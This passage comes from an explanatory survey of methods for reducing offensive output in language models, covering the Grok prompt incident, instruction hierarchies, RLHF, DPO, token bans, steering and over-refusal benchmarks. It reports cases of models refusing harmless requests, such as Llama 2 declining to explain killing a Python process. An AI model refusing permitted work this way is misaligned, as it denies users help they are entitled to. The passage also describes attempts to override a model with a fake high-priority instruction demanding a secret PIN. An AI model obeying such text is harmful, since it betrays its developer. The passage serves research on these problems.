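Outside reporting complicates this explanation. The three lines don't include the "politically incorrect" instruction from the weekend, which xAI removed on 8 July. The timing partly supports xAI's version, because the posts praising Hitler came after the second change, not straight after the first. But both sets of instructions were in place that day, so the first could have contributed. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, the historian Angus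 Johnston also disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. Copying the tone of earlier posts can't explain the widely shared thread he pointed to, in which Grok started the antisemitism itself and other users objected.

xAI says it found the three lines by experimenting with the prompt, but without those results outsiders can't tell how much each line mattered. Either way, a few lines were enough to undo much of Grok's restraint, and none of them asked for hatred. An engineer reading "Reply to the post just like a human" would have had little reason to expect praise for Hitler.

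A developer can change a model's behaviour within minutes by editing its prompt, without the training and testing that usually precede a new model. This is convenient, but it also makes such mistakes easy. Grok had failed in a similar way in May 2025, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to edit it without review.

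### Ranking instructions by who wrote them

If a system prompt forbids insults and a user demands one, the model cannot obey both. Developers train models to prioritise the more trusted source, an arrangement known as an instruction hierarchy. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea to work by Wallace and colleagues in 2024. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that resolving such conflicts is a different skill from ordinary instruction-following, because a model may carry out any single instruction perfectly and still follow the wrong one when two conflict.

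*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels:

1. The platform's own rules
2. The developer's system prompt
3. Settings for an individual user
4. The user's message
5. Documents and the output of tools, such as web pages

The model should follow both instructions if they are compatible and the higher-level one if they conflict. With five levels, there are ten pairs of levels that can conflict, and the training has to cover them all. The training uses a form of DPO, so one example might contain a preferred reply that follows the developer's ban on insults and a rejected reply that gives the user the insult they asked for.

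Users can try to get round the ranking of instructions by disguising their messages. One example in *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset for this problem, includes a demand for a secret PIN, labelled as a system instruction with a priority of 1,000. The model has to judge the text by its source, regardless of its label.

The training isn't fully reliable. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can give too much weight internally to the user's request, so that an unsafe request overrides the system prompt. Reminders in the prompt help somewhat. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, instructions to respect the hierarchy raised the share of replies that visibly did so from 1.3% to 9.1%. The models may have obeyed more often than these figures show, because the judge saw only the reply and could easily miss a model that followed the right instruction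 without saying so.

Even a perfect instruction hierarchy would protect the developer only from other people's instructions. In Grok's case the harmful lines were in the system prompt, so better obedience to the developer would not have helped. One of them was an instruction to reflect the tone of other people's posts, which gave the lowest-priority text an influence it should not have had.

### What prompting costs

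The model has to process the system prompt with every request, so a 1,000-token prompt adds a billion input tokens a day on a service that handles a million daily requests. Including examples of good replies makes the prompt longer, and having the model review a draft adds both input and output tokens.

Developers also have to test the exact wording of a prompt on the model they use. When Schick and colleagues removed the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from their self-diagnosis prompt, accuracy fell sharply for almost all the models, although other wording changes had little effect. Results from one model may not hold for another. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), the same prompt produced toxic text 27 times in 100 on a LLaMA model and 3 times in 100 on OLMo.

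Offensiveness is usually a small part of what a system prompt has to cover. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked and published system prompts, found that the leaked ones contained mostly operational detail, with much less about values or refusals. The study treats maintaining prompts as a software engineering problem, because they change between versions and old instructions can become a risk, as xAI said happened with Grok.

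## Which method works best when they are tested side by side?

No method wins every comparison. RLHF and DPO have each come out ahead in tests on offensive or harmful text, while word penalties are the surest way to keep a listed word out of a reply. Each of the main studies covers only some of the four methods, mostly on small models. In several, the researchers' own new method performed best.

### RLHF and DPO on Mistral-7B

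In *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, Klein and Nabi (2024) trained Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, in several ways and gave each version toxic and racist statements to continue. The statements came from a variant of ToxiGen, so many were probably hostile without containing slurs. They used HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, to judge the continuations. The training times are multiples of the time their own method took, which was about an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

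| Training | Toxic continuations | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | – |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 3.5 |
| PPO | 13.9% | 4 |
| DPO | 7.4% | 2.3 |
| Contrastive perplexity | 4.3% | 1 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Contrastive perplexity, the researchers' own method, trains the model on polite and toxic paraphrases of the same sentence, such as "The essay should be improved" and "The essay is total garbage", to make the toxic ones less likely.

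DPO left about half as much toxic text as PPO and trained in a little over half the time. But the results varied by 3 to 4 points between runs. PPO's reward also came from a hate-speech classifier instead of human comparisons, so this is only a partial test of RLHF. The training times are hard to interpret too. SimPO should train faster than DPO because it runs one fewer model, yet it took 50% longer. Klein and Nabi took the SimPO code from a different source, which may explain the difference.

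A low toxicity rate can also come from a broken model. When Klein and Nabi trained a version only to avoid the toxic paraphrases, its toxicity rate fell to zero because it wrote only strings of single characters. They therefore measured how similar each continuation was to its opening, treating a similarity of 0.3 or less as a sign of broken text. DPO scored 0.32 and PPO 0.35, compared with 0.48 for the untreated model, so some of their reduction in toxicity may come from continuations that had little to do with the opening.

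In *SP3O* (2026), reinforcement learning did better than an online version of DPO that trains on fresh replies from the current model. The reinforcement learning method, SP3O, was again the researchers' own, and it learns from preferences between segments of text, without a reward model. On difficult openings from RealToxicityPrompts, it consistently reached lower Detoxify scores than online DPO for the same KL divergence from the original model.

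### Reinforcement learning and steered decoding on GPT-2

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, compared reinforcement learning with PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, which steer each token while the model writes. They also introduced a method called TOLE. The older reinforcement learning methods in the comparison give every token in a reply the same reward, so the harmless words in an abusive sentence lose probability along with the insult. TOLE rewards each token by how much it changes a classifier's estimate that the text is clean:

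$$r_i = \sigma\big(P(\text{clean} \mid \text{text including token } i) - P(\text{clean} \mid \text{text before token } i)\big)$$

If the classifier gives "He called her" a 0.6 chance of being clean and "back" raises that to 0.9, the token's reward is σ(0.3), or 0.57. An insult that lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.1 gets a reward of σ(−0.5), or 0.38. To make the classifier harder to exploit, TOLE sorts the rewards into bands and adds random noise within each band, so the model learns roughly which tokens are better but not the classifier's exact scores.

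The table gives results for GPT-2 Large on non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts and on fiction-writing prompts. Quark is a reinforcement learning method from 2022.

| Method | Toxicity probability, web | Perplexity, web | Toxicity probability, fiction | Perplexity, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.520 | 11.3 | 0.610 | 13.0 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.590 | 36.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.050 | 91.2 |
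| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.156 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 0.130 | 18.2 | 0.132 | 18.3 |
| Quark | 0.118 | 17.2 | 0.102 | 17.2 |
| TOLE | 0.105 | 15.5 | 0.080 | 16.5 |

On this evidence, reinforcement learning removes as much toxic text as the best steering method, but its large apparent advantage in fluency comes from mismatched baselines, as in Deng and Raffel's comparison. Li and colleagues probably copied their web figures for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, which match the ones Liu and colleagues published in 2021. Relative to the right baselines, DExperts raised perplexity by 27%, PPO by 61% and TOLE by 37%.

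The toxicity comparison has a similar problem, because the 2023 version of Perspective scored DExperts at only 0.021. If Li and colleagues scored their own PPO outputs with a similar version, DExperts did far better than PPO rather than equally well.

Their human ratings avoid both problems but cover fewer methods. Five students scored the text from 0 to 10. GeDi got 5.1 for fluency and 7.5 for being non-toxic, Quark got 7.0 and 7.9, and TOLE got 7.0 and 8.2. This supports reinforcement learning over GeDi, but the students didn't rate PPO or DExperts.

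### Four preference methods on harmful requests

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO and DPO with two newer methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single replies labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO adds a comparison of the two replies in a pair to the ordinary supervised loss and, like SimPO, has no reference model. Janiak and colleagues used each method to train a version of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model, that had been fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The training data mixed ordinary and safety-related preferences. They also tested best-of-16, in which PPO's reward model picks the best of 16 replies from the demonstration-only model.

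The table gives the rate of harmful compliance at a temperature of 1. The familiar requests came from the same dataset as the safety training, and the other two columns show results on datasets the models had not seen.

| Method | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
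| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

All the methods looked fairly good on familiar requests, but PPO and DPO did much better than the rest on new ones while still refusing few harmless requests. The requests covered many kinds of harm, so the table doesn't show which method is best at preventing insults.

Best-of-16 and PPO used the same reward model, but best-of-16 complied with 74% of the DataAdvisor requests and PPO with 2%. Since the reward model was good enough to teach PPO to refuse, the more likely problem is that the 16 replies often included no refusal to pick. Consistent with this, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1, which makes the replies more varied, cut best-of-16's compliance from 88% to 74%.

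PPO and DPO differed more in style. DPO's answers were often too long, but it was more likely to suggest a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request. PPO best balanced brevity with helpful refusals. DPO and KTO kept their accuracy best on unfamiliar ordinary questions. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with human annotators 98% of the time on safety but only 63% of the time on conciseness, so the findings about length are less reliable.

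### Removing listed phrases from Gemma-3-12B

Paech and colleagues tested a plain list of banned words, which none of the studies above includes, against backtracking, DPO and their own token-level preference training. They used lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 phrases that Gemma-3-12B overuses. A language model graded the writing out of 100, and the untreated model scored 67.8.

| Method | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality |
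|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 100% | Slightly above the untreated model |
| Token-level preference training | 83% to 92% | 67.3 to 68.9 |
| DPO | 81% to 82% | 54.6 to 63.0 |
| Token bans | – | 28 with 8,000 phrases |

Paech and colleagues say DPO lowered quality by 6 to 15 points, although the scores in their table show a drop of 5 to 13. The drop was larger in long stories, where DPO with 8,000 phrases cut the score from 51.3 to 26.9. DPO also reduced vocabulary variety by up to 26%.

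This was an unusual test for DPO, which normally compares whole replies. Paech and colleagues used a format they had designed for their own method, in which each training pair contrasted single tokens at the point where a listed phrase began. They also trained both methods until the model preferred the better token in 85% of pairs. In a separate experiment with 1,000 phrases, DPO's writing quality started to fall sharply when that share reached about 40%. A higher β prevented much of this damage but also made DPO remove fewer phrases.

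The listed phrases were clichés, not insults, so only some of the results carry over. Backtracking would be as thorough with slurs, because it checks the text for every item on the list. Its perfect score carries over least, though, because the model may replace a slur with another insult, whereas almost any replacement for a cliché is an improvement. Token bans and DPO should both do less damage. The bans would cover a few hundred offensive words instead of 8,000 common phrases, and with DPO, an assistant that seldom writes slurs needs less correction than a model whose favourite phrases are on the list.

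### Instructions and word bans in the game of Taboo

Paech and colleagues did not test written instructions in this comparison. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with bans using 194 cards from the Italian edition of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word for others to guess without using a set of forbidden words. The models were Gemma-3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that can answer with or without written reasoning. The table gives the share of descriptions that obeyed the rules, which also exclude words related to the forbidden ones.

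| Method | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Written instruction | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Token bans | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Internal steering | 55.7% | – | – |

Reasoning made the instruction far more effective, probably because the model could check a draft before answering. With reasoning, the instruction seems to work better than the token bans, but the score counts descriptions that give away the answer as well as those that use forbidden words. With the bans on, gpt-oss-20b wrote no forbidden words but used the answer in 7.7% of descriptions with reasoning and 17.5% without. The prompt had not told it to avoid the answer, which was probably sometimes the most likely word left after the bans.

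The bans were also crude. They blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, and 2,171 on one card. That card's forbidden list included the phrase "per la miseria", so the program banned every token that overlapped with the common Italian words "per" and "la".

Despite this, the bans produced the most useful descriptions. Human players guessed the word 38% of the time from descriptions written under bans, 31% with internal steering and 23% with the instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the models too cautious, so their descriptions contained little information. The study had only eight players, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

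Avoiding a particular word is much easier than avoiding offence. A program can check whether a description contains "per", but people often disagree about whether a remark is insulting. The forbidden words on a Taboo card also fit in a short prompt, whereas nobody can list every way to demean someone. The aim of Taboo is to express the same idea in other words, and a model that does this with an insult still insults someone. The 97.4% therefore shows how well a model can follow a precise instruction, but it doesn't show how often an instruction like "be respectful" will work.

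Internal steering adds a fixed vector to the numbers inside the model to push it away from a concept. It did badly at Taboo, where it also made the model switch out of Italian in 45% of the descriptions, but it did better against toxicity. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared steering against a written safety instruction on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The paper's two methods steer only at tokens where the text is drifting towards toxicity. Both reduced toxicity more than the instruction did, unless they were allowed to steer very few tokens.

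Eshraghi and colleagues also checked what the treatments did to Gemma's answers to ordinary requests. Two judge models compared each answer with one from the untreated model:

| Treatment | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction | 42% | 46% | 23.5 |
| Steering every token | 43% | 45% | 41.2 |
| Selective steering, half the tokens | 56% | 56% | 23.9 |

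The untreated model's perplexity was 23.0. The instruction and steering every token both made answers slightly worse, while selective steering seems to have improved them. Prompting was at a disadvantage because these were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. A single vector may also suit a broad trait such as hostility better than five particular words, which would explain why steering did worse than prompting in one study and better in the other.

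### Why scores from different papers don't line up

Published scores from different papers can't reliably rank the methods, because scores for the same method can differ widely. For GPT-2 Large trained with PPO, Deng and Raffel cite a toxicity probability of 0.044, while Li and colleagues report 0.130 on the same measure. Different training settings or different versions of Perspective could account for this threefold gap.

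Even the ranking of two methods can change between tests. Liu and colleagues found a lower expected maximum toxicity for DExperts (0.314) than for GeDi (0.363). Saglam and Kalogerias reran both methods because Perspective had changed, and found 0.527 for DExperts and 0.297 for GeDi. Their test also used harder prompts, fewer attempts and a low temperature, which may have weakened DExperts in particular.

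Percentage reductions are hard to compare across experiments. DPO cut the toxicity of Mistral-7B by 78% in Klein and Nabi's experiment and by 62% in Yang and colleagues'. The first figure is the drop in the share of continuations that HateBERT classified as toxic, and the second is the drop in the average Detoxify score. The experiments also used different training pairs and openings.

A fair comparison needs the same starting model, openings, reply length, number of attempts, temperature and classifier version. Few pairs of papers match on all of these, so a ranking that recurs in separate studies is more informative than any single score. For example, PPO and DPO both beat newer variants on hostile or unfamiliar prompts in separate studies by Klein and Nabi and by Janiak and colleagues.

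### What each method costs

Developers often choose a method based on price and access before they consider toxicity scores. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), RLHF with PPO has to coordinate four models: the one in training, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. DPO needs only the first two, and *Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it needs no newly generated answers during training. But DPO depends heavily on clean data, and the survey warns that wrong or reversed preference labels can distort what the model learns.

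| | RLHF | DPO | Token penalisation | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Human or AI comparisons of replies | Pairs of better and worse replies | A word list, or labelled text for a second model | None, or a few examples |
| Training cost | Highest: up to four models, plus fresh replies | Lower: two models and no fresh replies | None for a list; small for a second model | None |
| Cost per reply | None | None | Almost none for a list; more with a second model or backtracking | Reading the instructions every time |
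| Access required | Weights | Weights | Logits, or a provider's bias setting | Text only |
| Speed of change | Slow: new comparisons, training and tests | Faster, but still a new training run | Minutes for a list | Minutes |
| Typical failure | The model exploits errors in the reward model | Good replies lose probability along with bad ones | Insults outside the list get through, and harmless uses don't | Other instructions override it |

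A developer pays for RLHF or DPO training once per model but pays for a system prompt on every request. For a small company with a few thousand users, prompting is usually cheaper, and it may be the only method available. A developer with a billion users can spread the cost of training over so many replies that it hardly matters.

### Using the methods together

Researchers often combine methods by using the slower ones to produce training data, so that users don't have to wait for them later. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) describes a model that rewrites its own toxic sentences and is then trained with DPO to prefer each rewrite to the original. The rewritten corpus of Shao and colleagues and the backtracking corrections of Paech and colleagues also serve as training data.

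A chat product can combine the developer's training, a company's system prompt and a filter on the finished reply to handle problems on different timescales. If a new slur appears, the company can add it to the filter or the prompt the same day, and the developer can cover it in the next round of training.

The layers also depend on each other. As with InstructGPT, training a model to follow instructions makes both prompts for respect and prompts for abuse more effective. A filter that ignores the prompt is therefore useful, because it can still catch an insult caused by a badly written instruction.

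A company without access to the model's weights can also train a small model to rewrite the replies. Klein and Nabi tested this on text from Mistral-7B. After an ordinary instruction-following model rewrote the text, 24.1% of it was still toxic, compared with 9.9% after rewriting by a version trained with contrastive perplexity. The rewriting model doesn't depend on which model wrote the reply, so the company can keep it when it switches providers, but each reply takes a second round of generation.

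Adding a second safeguard helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose training leaves 100 abusive replies in every million, and a filter catches 90% of abuse. If the filter catches 90% of these replies too, only 10 reach users. But if the filter uses the same classifier that provided the reward during training, most of the remaining 100 will be veiled insults that the classifier can't detect. The filter might then catch only 20, and 80 would reach users.

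## What does harmlessness cost in helpfulness?

Training a model to avoid harm can make it less useful in three ways. First, it may refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. When a user asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), Meta's Llama 2 said it could not explain how to "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process" (quoted in Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*). Second, the model may answer so cautiously that the answer is useless, as when Anthropic's early assistants recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Third, it may get worse at unrelated tasks, such as mathematics.

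Refusals are the easiest of these to count, so researchers have studied them most. Bland answers often go unnoticed because a test that only checks whether the model answered counts them as successes.

### Why the two rewards conflict

Bai and colleagues had separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they could train a reward model on one kind and test it on the other. These models picked the preferred reply much less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, because what they had learned from one kind of comparison led them to favour the wrong reply in the other. For example, if a user wants help planning a bank robbery, the reply that best follows the request is usually the more harmful one.

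Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons mostly solved this problem, especially in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can score each kind by its own standard.

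The assistants trained on these rewards could still become too cautious, because refusing is easier to learn than helping. "I can't answer that" probably gets a very good harmlessness score on any provocative prompt, while a helpful answer requires knowledge and skill. In an early version, the assistant's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the comparison data when its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

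They would have preferred what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explained what was wrong with a harmful request and tried to talk the user out of it. Their data contained few examples of such replies.

### Setting a limit on harm

A single reward has to fix how much helpfulness is worth giving up to avoid a given amount of harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) sets a limit on harm instead. The developer trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness. If *r* is the reward, *c* the cost and *d* the highest acceptable average cost, the aim is to

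$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

The usual KL penalty also applies. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the training program handles the limit by using PPO to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big]$$

Here λ is the weight given to harm. During training, the program raises λ when the average harm score is over the limit and lowers it when the score is under.

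Suppose a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The limit *d* is 0, and a positive cost means a reply is harmful. The last three columns give each reply's score at different values of λ.

| Reply | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for stealing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −7 |
| Warning signs to watch for | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Refusal | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 9 |

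If the developer fixes λ by guesswork, any of the three replies could score best. If the program adjusts λ instead, it rises from 0 while the model is writing instructions for stealing. Once λ passes 1/3, the reply giving warning signs scores best, the cost drops below the limit and λ stops rising. It never reaches 3, where refusing would start to score best.

The limit is weak because it applies only to the average cost. A model could give instructions for stealing a third of the time and warning signs the rest of the time, and still average exactly 0. Several later methods change the limit or how training enforces it, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO pursues the same goal as Safe RLHF without reinforcement learning. The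 paper's own method, LARA, leaves the weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

### Partial answers in place of refusals

A thief could send the shopkeeper's question word for word, so a rule based only on the question will be wrong for one of them. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that scores the reply instead. The model first learns to reason about OpenAI's written policies. During reinforcement learning, a reply loses reward in proportion to the severity of any unsafe content and gains reward for answering the question or helping indirectly, for example by suggesting a safer alternative. A model trained this way would give both the shopkeeper and the thief the warning signs.

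OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained this way, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI reports the same pattern in controlled experiments. These tests covered harm in general. With offensive language, a partial answer is often easy to find. For example, if a user asks for a cruel joke about a colleague's religion, the model could write one about the colleague's parking instead.

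*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method still has the model refuse harmful requests but steers it towards explaining why and offering something constructive.

### Tests of over-refusal

*XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The safe prompts include figures of speech, words with two meanings and questions about fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's criminal history. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one version of Llama 2 called the question "not meaningful" and didn't answer it. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which the model reacts to particular words regardless of the sentence's meaning. A list of banned words has the same flaw, but here the model learned it in training. System prompts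 changed how often models refused, but none reliably made a model safe without also making it too cautious.

Newer models soon found *XSTest* too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, therefore automated the writing of harder prompts:

1. A model with few safety restrictions writes 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, including hate and harassment.
2. The same model rewrites each request into five harmless ones that other models might still refuse.
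3. Three other models vote on whether each rewritten prompt is safe, and the program keeps those that win a majority.

This produced about 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the prompts that pass the vote are actually harmful.

Cui and colleagues also selected about 1,000 especially hard prompts, each of which several leading models had refused. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of these, Llama-2-70B 96.0% and Llama-3.1-70B only 3.0%. The high rates are partly due to this selection. On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73%.

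Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Successive versions of GPT-3.5 show the same pattern. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hard harmless prompts it refused fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful ones.

Instructing models to be both helpful and safe made them refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. GPT-3.5 refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones. Mistral Large had a better trade-off, refusing about 20% more harmful prompts and 10% more harmless ones.

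### The 2026 audit of open models

Al Hasan and Biswas reached a different conclusion about the trade-off. They collected more than 7 million replies from 21 open models to four sets of prompts: OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen and BOLD, a set of harmless prompts about people and groups drawn from Wikipedia. Two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, counting evasive replies as refusals.

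The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that lead to an unsafe reply. These are some of the results on *OR-Bench*, as judged by Llama-3.3-70B:

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

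*OR-Bench* has only 655 harmful prompts, so 0.30% is about two unsafe replies and 0.16% is one. Llama and Qwen therefore complied with harmful prompts about equally often, but Llama refused 14 times as many harmless prompts. DeepSeek refused almost no harmless prompts but gave unsafe replies to nearly 30% of the harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures.

The correlation between models' over-refusal rates and their rates of complying with harmful requests was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the first rate is essentially useless for predicting the second. That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without Airavata, the published *OR-Bench* rates have a correlation of about −0.4, which suggests a modest trade-off but could be chance with so few models.

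The audit and the *OR-Bench* study also measured different things. Cui and colleagues compared how often models refused harmful and harmless prompts, and both rates partly reflect how readily a model refuses anything. Al Hasan and Biswas count a response that argues against a hateful request as safe, but Cui and colleagues don't count it as a refusal. A model can therefore have a low harmful compliance rate without refusing much.

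The audit's figures for harmful compliance are less reliable than those for over-refusal. The correlation between the two judges' rates was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other put it at 1.12%. Their ratings differed mostly on replies that gave indirect help or added a disclaimer.

To decide which judge to trust, one researcher checked 50 replies on which the judges reportedly disagreed. The paper says the researcher agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and with the Qwen judge on 41. The two figures can't both be right, because when the judges give a reply different labels, the researcher can agree with at most one of them.

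### What the rates mean for a million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests and 1% of them are harmful. If the *OR-Bench* rates applied to all of them, the results would be:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests met |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 110,088 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7,920 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 2,574 | 2,971 |

Compared with DeepSeek, Llama would give about 2,900 fewer harmful replies but refuse about 107,500 more harmless requests, or 37 for each harmful reply prevented. Because harmless requests are much more common, even a low over-refusal rate affects many people.

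But the rates come from prompts that researchers wrote to look harmful, and most real requests don't look harmful. Cui and colleagues note that ordinary prompts produce "very few refusal cases", so they had to create borderline ones. If only 1% of the harmless requests were borderline and Llama answered all the others, it would refuse about 1,100 harmless requests instead of 110,000. It would then make roughly one extra refusal for every three harmful replies it prevented.

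The true number depends on who uses the service. A company that handles harassment complaints would receive far more borderline requests than one that offers recipes. The harmful compliance rates may also differ in practice, since real users may be more or less skilled at disguising what they want.

### How harmless words come to trigger refusals

Safety training usually pairs harmful requests with refusals, but most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that the model learns to refuse in response to these harmless cues too, and call them refusal triggers. One of their training examples asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. "Explain the steps", "filing cabinet" and "documents" come before a refusal, so the model may later refuse to explain how to open a filing cabinet legally.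 For offensive language, refusal triggers might include the name of an insulted group or a request to write a joke.

To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 with few safety restrictions, using only harmful requests and refusals. The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before training and all of them afterwards. When they added ordinary requests with helpful answers to the training data, it still refused 71%. This fell to 45% when they rewrote the cleaned-up requests to be much less like the originals.

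In a related test, Llama 2's internal representations of the harmless requests it refused were closer to the triggers than its representations of the harmless requests it answered.

Their remedy is to train the model on the cleaned-up requests, paired with helpful answers. They compared training on 248 of these with training on about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. In both cases, the model also trained on harmful requests paired with refusals.

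| Helpful examples used in training | Everyday requests refused | School maths problems refused | Hard *OR-Bench* prompts refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| 22,000 ordinary examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 cleaned-up requests | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The small, matched set of 248 cleaned-up requests did far better than the large, general set of ordinary examples. With the ordinary examples, the model refused almost every school maths problem, which suggests it had learned to refuse nearly any request phrased as a question or task. The cleaned-up requests taught it that such phrasing is harmless.

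Even so, the matched set didn't eliminate over-refusal. Xue and colleagues say that their method makes refusals less frequent than before training, but this happened in only two of their 20 comparisons. The model also answered more harmful requests than it did when trained on the ordinary examples. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they could have missed evasive replies and misclassified safe answers to harmful requests.

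### Losing unrelated skills

Safety training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but slightly raised larger models' scores, with similar results for programming. The small models may have done worse partly because almost all the training comparisons used replies written by the largest model.

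In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained Falcon 11B, an open model, on 47,077 pairs of safer and less safe replies. They compared DPO with ten related methods. When a system prompt instructed the original model to be toxic, its average Perspective score on toxic openings was above 0.6. The best methods, IPO and a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels, lowered the average to below 0.07.

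Alami and colleagues conclude that this improvement came at the expense of other abilities, particularly mathematics. These are some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Mathematics | Following instructions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.012 | 0.387 | 0.253 |
| DPO | 0.004 | 0.373 | 0.260 |
| Label-tolerant DPO | 0.002 | 0.387 | 0.262 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.274 | 0.261 |
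| NCA | 0.015 | 0.371 | 0.262 |

The original model solved only about 1% of the maths problems, so its score had almost no room to fall. The model trained with IPO got worse at following instructions, which is a clearer loss. Label-tolerant DPO reduced toxicity about as well and lost nothing on that test, so the loss wasn't necessary for safety. Alami and colleagues recommend NCA, another preference method, as the best balance. They didn't test over-refusal, so some of the fall in toxicity could have come from refusing harmless requests.

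Skill losses are easier to measure in models that are good at maths and programming to begin with. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, trained several reasoning models in different ways. These are the averages for Qwen3-1.7B:

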